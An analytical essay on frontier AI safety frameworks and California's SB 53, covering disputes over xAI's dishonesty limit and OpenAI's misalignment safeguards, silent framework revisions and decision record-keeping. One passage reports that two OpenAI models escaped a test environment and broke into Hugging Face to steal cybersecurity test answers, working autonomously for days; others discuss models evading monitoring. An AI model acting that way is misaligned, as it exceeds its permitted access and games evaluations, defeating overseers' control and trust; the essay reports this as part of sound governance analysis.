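xAI argued that this was a coding model and suggested that its safety training might have raised the score by teaching it to answer every request that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. But in the same model card, xAI notes that people can use the model for general chat, and gives this as the reason for running mostly the same tests as on Grok 4. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts as an agent, as coding models do.

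xAI had a better defence available and did not use it. The last section of its framework allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI could have argued that a cheap and fast coding model was such a release. The passage doesn't say who weighs the benefits, what counts as a benefit or whether xAI must give reasons, so it could excuse almost any score. A court might still hold that a specific limit prevails over a general remark about what is "conceivable". But the exception would at least have given xAI's lawyers something to work with.

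An exact number is not enough if the developer does not have to publish the result. The same framework required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test, but stated only that xAI "may publish" such results. AI Lab Watch noticed that the Grok Code Fast 1 card does not report whether the model met this limit.

### A condition in the wrong column

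The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at all. The parties mostly agreed on the facts. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and had no misalignment safeguards that met its own standard. It had been monitoring the model's use inside the company but reviewed that activity only afterwards, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards.

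The framework's main table has columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, OpenAI wrote "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". That column does not mention autonomy, although in the risk column OpenAI warns that a model could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

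OpenAI argues that the safeguards exist to deal with the risk, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had also breached SB 53, which OpenAI denied. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

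The critics' reading is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. The same column limits the safeguards against misuse to external deployment, so the drafters knew how to add a condition there when they wanted one. Elsewhere the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI should argue in its safeguards report that the model lacks this capability, and cannot use that claim as a reason to skip the report.

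In OpenAI's favour, a second table, which covers capabilities still under research, puts the requirement for a misalignment report in the row for long-range autonomy. But that row requires the report whenever a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories". Taken literally, this is a much wider duty than the one in dispute, because it would include models that are High only in biology.

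Interpretations from before anyone had a stake in the text's meaning are useful evidence. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed safeguards against misalignment as a consequence of High cyber capability, but qualified this with "probably". So a careful reader had noticed the ambiguity roughly ten months before OpenAI reported noticing it.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity and long-range autonomy capabilities in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. It admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking that capability because it had seen no evidence of it.

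The same system card gives at least some reason for doubt. It reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours on hard cyber tasks. This does not prove autonomy, since the card does not say how much direction the testers gave. But if OpenAI had been equally cautious about both capabilities, it would have had to apply the safeguards on either reading. Larkfield's rewritten clause therefore treats a model as cyber-capable if the test gives no valid result.

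The two companies' defences would lead a reviewer to different evidence. xAI did not dispute that the limit existed but argued that the score did not matter for this model, so the reviewer would look for an exception. OpenAI argued that its duty had never arisen, so the reviewer would have to interpret the trigger and assess how autonomous the model was. A developer in OpenAI's position could also contest a state fine by invoking fair notice, the principle that the state may not punish anyone under a rule whose requirements were unclear.

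Events soon tested OpenAI's interpretation. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

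Experts also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. A model can reach that level by finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought this might leave room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been of the most severe kind. A model can also reach it by carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. This second route does not mention severity, but a reviewer would have to decide whether the strategy was novel and Hugging Face was hardened, which is not much easier than judging severity. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the Critical level, and promised a technical report after its review.

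### The case against precision

Exact thresholds go out of date. OpenAI introduced a new cyber test in April 2025 and had expanded it three times by February 2026. By July 2025 it had also replaced its set of hacking challenges, partly to remove trivial ones. If its framework had named the tests it used in April 2025, OpenAI would soon have had to rely on challenges it considered too easy. It could have run better tests as well, but only the named ones would have counted under the framework.

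xAI has changed its test of honesty too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results on "a modified version" of MASK. The changes may be improvements, but a limit written for the original test does not tell a reviewer what score on the modified one is acceptable.

A sharp limit can also encourage developers to aim for scores just below it. Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (She calls this the model's honesty rate, but presumably means dishonesty.) This score could easily be a coincidence and doesn't show that xAI did anything wrong, but it would not be hard for a developer to get such a score on purpose.

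Suppose a model would lie on 51% of questions in the long run. On a single run of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, it would lie on fewer than 50% about a quarter of the time. If the developer may run the test five times with fresh questions and report whichever run it likes, it has about a three in four chance of getting at least one result under the 50% limit.

A clause can prevent this by fixing the number of runs and requiring the developer to report all of them. It can also build in a margin. If the limit were 45%, the same model would pass by luck less than once in 10,000 runs. Neither remedy helps if the developer trains the model on questions like those in the test, because the score would be accurate but reveal little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

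Holden Karnofsky complained that Anthropic's earlier policy put the company under pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent. Crossing certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building, so the people running the tests and judging the results knew that finding a dangerous capability could badly hurt the business. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. He was defending the company's decision to abandon the policy, so he had an interest in stressing the policy's faults, though a company gains little by admitting that its safety judgements were under commercial pressure.

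This seems to be an argument against severe consequences more than against exact thresholds. Suppose a Larkfield model solves 23 of the 40 tasks and the limit is 20. An employee who wants to avoid a delay would have to rerun the test, change it or hide the result, and each of these might leave a trace. Under the original clause, the employee would face the same pressure but could avoid the delay more easily, by writing that 23 tasks did not amount to a "significant" capability.

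Precise wording shifts some of the pressure for a favorable result to the testing stage, where the developer chooses the tests and how hard to push the model. A test that doesn't push hard enough can make a dangerous model look safe. Full elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full capabilities, is meant to prevent this, but only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey commit the developer to it.

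OpenAI's decisions in 2026 fit Karnofsky's account only in part. The company declared that GPT-5.3-Codex had a capability it could not confirm, and it had safeguards against misuse ready. It found no long-range autonomy in the model, and it said it was not ready for what finding such autonomy would have required. Karnofsky's argument predicts this pattern, although OpenAI may still have judged the model correctly.

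In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level, making it the first model the company had classified as Critical. The 2025 framework attached its heaviest consequence to this finding, so companies do not always deny a capability when admitting it has serious consequences for them.

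One reason may be that OpenAI could end the halt itself. The framework required OpenAI to stop development only until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. It announced Astra's level together with stronger safeguards for the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%. A developer can plan for that cost, whereas an open-ended pause could let competitors overtake it. The Hugging Face breach had also made it harder to deny that OpenAI's models were good at hacking.

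Drafters could therefore reduce the pressure by choosing consequences that a developer can realistically carry out. But some dangers may not yet have an adequate safeguard, and in those cases only a pause would protect anyone.

### Fixing the procedure and leaving the measure open

Lawyers describe a similar choice as one between rules and principles. A rule, such as "less than 1 out of 2", sets in advance what the developer must do. With a principle, such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, someone has to decide what it requires in each case. It is easier to show that a developer broke a rule, but principles last longer and make it harder for a developer to satisfy the words while defeating their purpose.

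A possible compromise is to write rules for the procedure and leave the choice of test to the developer. Larkfield could promise this:

> Before testing a model, the head of safety must choose the best available cyber tests, record why, and state which results would count as dangerous. Larkfield must publish this record when it releases the model.

A reviewer who knows nothing about cybersecurity could show a breach of this clause by finding that the record is missing or that Larkfield wrote it after seeing the results. The clause would also still apply however many times the tests changed.

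OpenAI's framework already works somewhat like this. Staff compile the test results into a report, a Safety Advisory Group reviews it using "holistic judgment", and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and to publishing its reasons for major releases. This helped outsiders considerably in February 2026, when The Midas Project and others could challenge the claim about autonomy because OpenAI had published it in the system card.

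But the procedure did not resolve the dispute. OpenAI could say that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process", and its critics could not show otherwise. If a framework requires only written reasons, a developer can follow every step, give poor reasons for a bad decision, and still comply.

Larkfield could narrow this gap and still be free to change its tests. The clause above already requires it to state in advance which results would count as dangerous. OpenAI's framework also refers to "pre-determined" levels that indicate a dangerous capability, but it doesn't give the numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI later changed them. Larkfield could also promise that whenever it replaces a test, it will run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both scores. If xAI had done this for Grok 4.20, a reviewer could have seen whether the modified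 MASK was easier to pass.

Someone would still have to judge whether Larkfield had chosen good tests. Stelling and colleagues suggest that third-party audits can hold a company accountable even if it has made no firm public commitment, because the auditor can check what the company does, and they give credit for such audits on some criteria. Leaving the choice of tests open is much easier to accept if an independent expert can question that choice.

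The objections to precision apply to only some parts of a commitment. Measurements and thresholds become outdated, and consequences put pressure on the people who judge the results. Developers can already include a named decision-maker, a deadline, a firm verb and a closed list of exceptions, which have neither problem.

OpenAI could also have avoided its dispute without better tests. As the Midas Project argued, it should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. One more sentence in the safeguards column would have been enough: "This applies only to models with long-range autonomy, and we will assume that a model has it unless our tests rule it out."

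## Which document and which version a developer can be held to

If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June 2026 instead of February, a reviewer applying SB 53 would have started with a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published on 28 May. That framework does not contain the disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment, so the same model with the same safeguards might have broken the law in February but complied with it in June.

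Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary framework and a statutory one, and they revise both. A reviewer therefore has to identify which document governs, and then which version, before interpreting the text.

### Two frameworks at one company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. But the policy stayed voluntary when Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. OpenAI (2026) made a similar split in May, when it published a new document that it said applied relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, the "foundation" of its approach, to specific legal duties.

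| Document | Main risks | What the company promises | Company's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, a roughly yearly third-party check on procedure | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation | Tiers of risk, protection of model weights, response to incidents | Its SB 53 framework |
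| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards tied to the High and Critical levels | Its own approach, which can go beyond the law |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Tiers of risk, "appropriate" safeguards, reports on models | Its SB 53 framework |

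For both companies, the statutory and voluntary frameworks each contain material that the other lacks. A reviewer interested in cyberattacks would need Anthropic's statutory framework, because its voluntary policy no longer covers them. The yearly third-party check is in the voluntary policy, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic skipped that check, it would break a public promise but, judging by how it divides the two documents, probably not violate SB 53.

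The companies have respectable reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy to mean things like existential threats, which differs from California's definition, and it does not want to expand the policy to cover every legal duty. OpenAI also wants its own definitions of risk and doesn't want its approach to depend on a legal computing threshold. These reasons justify a separate compliance document, but they don't explain why OpenAI's firmest promises about safeguards are in the document that it does not designate as its SB 53 framework.

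A company's label may not determine which documents SB 53 covers, because the law defines a framework by its content, and the voluntary frameworks seem to fit that definition. California's Attorney General could also note that OpenAI describes its two frameworks as "together" setting out its practices. OpenAI would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which one. OpenAI's answer seems stronger, since treating every safety document as binding would discourage developers from publishing anything extra. Still, a developer that lied about following a voluntary framework could violate the law's ban on false statements.

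OpenAI's designation leaves it unclear which document, if any, served as its statutory framework for the first five months of 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January, but the corpus of safety frameworks in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists no statutory framework from OpenAI before 28 May. If the Preparedness Framework filled that role in the meantime, the promise in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was enforceable. If it didn't, and OpenAI had designated nothing else, the company may have failed to publish a required framework.

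OpenAI also maintains a Safety and Security Framework under the EU's code of practice, and it describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of that document. A European regulator could therefore be judging OpenAI against a fuller text than the public can read.

### The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This time the watchdog relied on the statutory framework, alleging that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing the required risk assessment for loss of control. The models' system cards did not mention the framework's tiers for any risk category. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness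 Framework instead.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The strength of the allegation depends on what OpenAI promised, and its text promises less than the news coverage suggests. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to assessing every model in four categories, assigning a tier from one to three in each, and applying different safeguards for each tier. But OpenAI sets out no tiers for manipulation, whose assessment it calls "exploratory", and lists no safeguards for individual tiers. It promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting, but does not explicitly promise to publish the tier.

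For cyberattacks, the omission may make little practical difference, because OpenAI's description of Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. Anyone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra as Critical can work out that it belongs in Tier 3.

Readers can't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category and its category for AI self-improvement covers only part of the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long sections on alignment and on whether the model can evade monitoring, with tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. These sections are relevant to the tiers for loss of control, which depend partly on whether a model can escape detection. But readers would have to work out the tier from the test results without OpenAI's help.

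The Midas Project's best evidence is OpenAI's unqualified statement, which Forlini doesn't quote, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control under its framework. If OpenAI made the estimate, it should have summarised the result in the report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model. If it made no estimate, the statement in its framework was wrong. OpenAI could reply that the alignment sections are the summary, or that a tier was not "practicable". A regulator would have to see the company's internal assessment to decide.

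The allegation therefore seems plausible for loss of control, weaker for cyberattacks, and weakest for manipulation, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

OpenAI's reply also shows how paired documents can confuse a review. Citing a thorough assessment under the Preparedness Framework answers the charge only if that assessment also meets the statutory framework's requirements, though it may reassure the public either way. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by adding a table to each system card that converts its High and Critical ratings into tiers and gives a separate result for loss of control.

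### An open weakening and a silent one

If a document's wording has changed, a reviewer also needs to identify the right version. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model became too capable for the security in place, the company would pause training until it had implemented the required standard. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

In version 3.0, released on 24 February, Anthropic made its promise to delay a highly capable model depend on its competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Anthropic turned many of its other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals.

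In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the old commitment was never as firm as many readers assumed. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they prefer an openly explained change to a promise the company would break, or would escape by arguing that its model added little to the overall risk.

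Anthropic announced this weakening and defended it at length, so anyone who read the announcement would know that the old commitment no longer applied. But Zhu found that in the same revision Anthropic also removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its account of the revision.

Another silent change made Anthropic's commitment to security audits less specific but moved it into the company's statutory framework, which California can enforce. Version 2.2 planned audits with independent validation of risk assessments, sample checks on security controls and tests by well-known experts. After version 3.0, the nearest equivalent is a statement in the statutory framework that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu could compare the old wording only with the July 2026 text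 of that framework, so it is unclear when Anthropic wrote the replacement.

The pause commitment had changed in a similar way before. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing its scaling or delaying releases whenever its safety procedures fell behind. A year later, in version 2.0, it instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. In the changelog for that version, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could fairly say that the interim measures had to be adequate too, but a reader of the changelog would not have learned that the duty to pause had changed.

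In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic openly abandoned its commitment to pause, but it chose to be open about this, because it described the policy containing the commitment as voluntary.

### How often revisions are silent

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has tried to measure how much developers leave out when they describe their revisions. The corpus covers the twelve developers with published frameworks and includes 43 framework texts, 9 related documents, and whatever each company published about its changes.

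Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and coded 710 commitments, including those that appear only in the newer version. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold or trigger, the people responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the company must disclose, or the consequence. Rewording with the same force did not count. Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account alone, and put each material change into one of three groups:

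- Announced: the reader would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- Partly announced: the account identifies the commitment or its general class, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- Silent: the account doesn't identify the change even in general terms.

The silent revision rate has two forms:

> Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
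>
> Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and made 10 silently. The silent changes were 24% of the total, or 57% if the partly announced ones are included. In one silent change, OpenAI replaced a promise to continue enabling external research and government access to its models with a clause that left third-party evaluation to its discretion.

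Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. The other four were all by xAI, which published none.

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
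| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver (South Korea) 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Longer announcements were not much more complete. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and still left over half of the material changes unannounced or only partly announced. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

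Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 75% of the material changes that Zhu traced from an older version to a newer one. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Excluding these mixed changes lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

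By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but tended to be vaguer about weakenings. Zhu does not infer that this was intentional. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they have added.

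The study's main limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model coded them first, Zhu decided the disputed cases, and other Claude models checked the results. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the eight revisions in the table are to Anthropic's own policy. Two of the checking models agreed poorly with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change. Their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

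Most of the disagreement was over the line between announced and partly announced, but the line between partly announced and silent also moved. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more stable, although it counts vaguely mentioned changes as silent, which many people wouldn't. It is also closer to what a reviewer needs to know, because a reviewer can't tell from a vague mention which promise applies.

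The rates drop to 49% and 20% if Zhu counts each section of a framework once, instead of each commitment, and treats a section as announced when the company announced any change in it. There is no comparison with other industries, so nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

### Why a justification is not a list of changes

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification". The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

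A developer can justify a revision without revealing what it changed. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework, but in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which gives a reason but doesn't show that the discussions could become half as frequent.

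Both companies with paired frameworks promise somewhat more than SB 53 requires. OpenAI commits to recording "changes and justifications" for material updates in a changelog and publishing it within 30 days. According to Zhu, Anthropic's statutory framework has a similar provision. Since SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, the Attorney General could presumably enforce these promises.

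A record of changes to a framework may still give little detail. In March 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories of its statutory framework to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", but not whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach. Readers can't check, because Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework.

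Zhu proposes a duty of enumeration, under which a developer would list each material change and its direction. As evidence that the current duty isn't enough, Zhu notes that the strict rate was 60% for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those after. This comparison is weak because the later group includes a framework from a South Korean company and Anthropic's version 3.0, which the duty probably didn't cover because the policy was voluntary. The stronger argument is that a developer can satisfy a duty to give reasons without identifying the promises it has changed.

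### Keeping track of the text

The most complete record of a change is a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion. Anthropic has published one for each revision of its voluntary policy since version 2.2, except version 3.0. Zhu examined the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. Anthropic described the revision in its changelog as "mostly clarificatory". The redline marked all five changes, but Anthropic's written summaries omitted or only partly announced two of them.

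A redline marks a changed promise and a corrected typo in the same way, and a redline of a complete rewrite would consist almost entirely of deleted and inserted pages. For a revision like version 3.0, a more useful format would be a table that lists each old commitment, its replacement if any, and whether the new one is weaker. For Larkfield, the invented developer that dropped a word from its promise, the table would need only one row: "Section 4: 'external red-teaming' is now 'red-teaming'. Weaker."

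The policy's own changelog varies in its level of detail. For version 3.4, Anthropic lists five changes, including that it will now share fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. A reader can tell from this that fewer people may see the full report. For version 3.0, a much larger revision, Anthropic describes the change as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary elsewhere.

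Readers can trust a list of changes only if they can compare it with the old text. Anthropic promises to keep the current version of its voluntary policy on its website, but someone reviewing a past decision needs the old versions. Zhu had to retrieve fourteen documents from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. The three known versions that Zhu could not obtain were all of Anthropic's statutory framework, the document that California can enforce. The Attorney General may be able to demand copies, but journalists and researchers can't.

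A version number alone doesn't identify a text. In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, and the replacement covered only those that exceeded them. Developers should therefore archive every file with its date and a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the file.

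The need for archives is clearest with xAI. In August 2025, Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the numerical limit on dishonesty in xAI's framework. In June 2026, xAI replaced that limit with a general description of how it decides whether risks are acceptable, and Zhu found no account of the change. A reviewer who read only the current framework would not know the limit had existed.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, combines several of these remedies. It is dated, links to the previous version and includes a section for a changelog. It also has a key showing which passages come from the EU code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. If OpenAI marked its statutory framework this way, a reviewer could see which promises it had made to comply with California law.

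When a framework changes while a model is already in testing, it can be unclear which version applies. Suppose the developer Larkfield starts testing a model on 20 May under a framework that promises external red-teaming, publishes a version without the word "external" on 8 June, and releases the model on 10 June. If the version in force on the release date applies, a developer that is about to break a promise can delete it first. If the version from the start of testing always applies, the developer may have to keep running tests that it has since found to be useless.

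SB 53 makes the problem worse by giving a developer 30 days to publish a modified framework. Larkfield might claim that it adopted the weaker text on 8 June, even if it published nothing until July. Anthropic avoids this in its voluntary policy by promising to publish each new version on or before the date it takes effect. But neither that promise nor OpenAI's provision on updates covers models already in testing.

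A sensible rule would be that a weaker commitment applies only to models whose testing begins after the developer publishes it, while a stronger one applies from its effective date. A change that is partly stronger and partly weaker would count as weaker, as in Zhu's coding. If a test proved useless, the developer could replace it during testing if it published its reasons before releasing the model. For duties that continue after release, such as monitoring, the version in force on each day would apply.

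The same rule could cover clarifications. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI put a clarification in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could rely on it for later models, but for GPT-5.3-Codex itself, it would have to show that the old wording had always meant the same thing.

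## Records that show what the developer did

A reviewer who knows which text applied on a given day still needs evidence of what the developer did that day. When Google updated one of its models in February 2026, outsiders who asked about the safety tests had only a spokesperson's statement as evidence.

### Google's unseen evaluations

On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before it answers. The updated version scored far higher on a reasoning test than the standard Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the question of whether Google's framework required new evaluations.

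Gallagher reports that Google's spokesperson first relied on the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had run further tests, which showed the launch to be safe.

Both answers may be true. A model can score higher by spending more computing on each question, even if the model itself hasn't changed, and a cautious company might run tests it did not think were required. The two scores also come from different modes, one slow and one standard, so they don't isolate what the February update added. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly because Google released that model a week later. If she is right, people used a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it.

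Google could have settled the matter by providing an identifier for the model that ran on 12 February and a dated list of the extra evaluations. The dates matter because the spokesperson's statement could be true even if Google ran the tests only after the Midas Project started asking. In that case, Google launched the model without the tests, and the results happened to be good. If it finished them before launch, it may have kept its commitment.

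Under the EU's code, it would matter less whether Deep Think was a new model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists an increase in the computing a model uses to answer among the changes that can require a signatory to update its report on the model. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before release. SB 53 is looser because it requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

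### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose that organisations design automated systems to be "reviewable". At every stage, the organisation would keep the records someone needs to judge both a particular decision and the process behind it. They were writing about software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a welfare payment.

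The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing such a decision mostly examines how it was made rather than whether it was right. The court asks whether the proper official made the decision, considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and avoided even the appearance of bias. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so the court may have to reconstruct the process from other records.

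The approach carries over to frontier models fairly well, because release decisions also combine test results with human judgement. The court's interest in process roughly matches the question of compliance, and the merits of a decision match the question of adequacy. Reviewability therefore has the same limit as a compliance review, since a company can keep excellent records of a reckless decision.

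Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into twelve steps, from commissioning a system to investigating it afterwards. They include the human steps because people who build a system often don't think to record who chose the data, which options the team rejected or who approved the result. They also insist on records of "what actually occurs", since daily practice drifts from written procedure. A safety framework is a written procedure, so it doesn't show that anyone followed it.

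A company that hands over every record can bury the one relevant page, deliberately or through carelessness. Incomplete records can also mislead. If Larkfield, the invented developer, logged every test but none of its meetings, a reviewer would probably look for the fault in the tests. Cobbe and colleagues say records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them. Those criteria are too general to use for deciding what to record, so a framework needs a specific list.

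### The record of one decision

The decision most worth recording is whether a model has reached a capability threshold and, if so, whether the developer may release it. Suppose Larkfield has adopted the invented cyber clause from earlier. If a model solves 20 of the 40 hacking tasks in any of five runs, outside experts must attack its safeguards for 200 hours before release. Larkfield releases a model on 30 September and leaves this record:

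| Entry | What Larkfield wrote | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Build 212. The model file tested and the file released have the same hash. Filters changed on 26 September. | Did Larkfield test the model it released? |
| Test settings and elicitation | Version 2 of the cyber test, 40 tasks, five runs, refusals off, coding tools on, up to six hours per task. Finished 20 September. | Did the test follow the clause, and did it push the model hard enough? |
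| Raw results | 17, 19, 23, 18 and 16 tasks solved. Transcripts of every attempt in the archive. | Did the model reach the threshold? |
| Safeguards tested | Four outside experts, 206 hours, 11 flaws, 3 of them serious. Larkfield fixed all three by 26 September, and the experts confirmed this. | Did Larkfield meet the conditions for release? |
| Reasons | Cyber-capable because of the third run. Released because the experts had finished and no serious flaw remained. | Why did Larkfield decide as it did? |
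| Signatures | Head of safety: results on 21 September, release on 29 September. | Did the right person decide, and in time? |
| Dissent | One expert rated a fourth flaw serious. The other three rated it moderate, and it is still open. | Did anyone see a problem? |
| Departures | Test finished 10 days before release, not 14. Chief executive published the reasons on 28 September. | Did Larkfield break a rule, and does an exception cover it? |

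The five scores average 18.6. If Larkfield had kept only the average, the model would appear to have stayed below the limit of 20.

The dissent entry reveals the main doubt about this release. The clause obliges Larkfield to fix every flaw that the outside experts "rate as serious", but it doesn't specify whether one expert's rating is enough. If it is, Larkfield broke the clause. Without this entry, a reviewer would see that Larkfield had fixed all three serious flaws and would find no problem.

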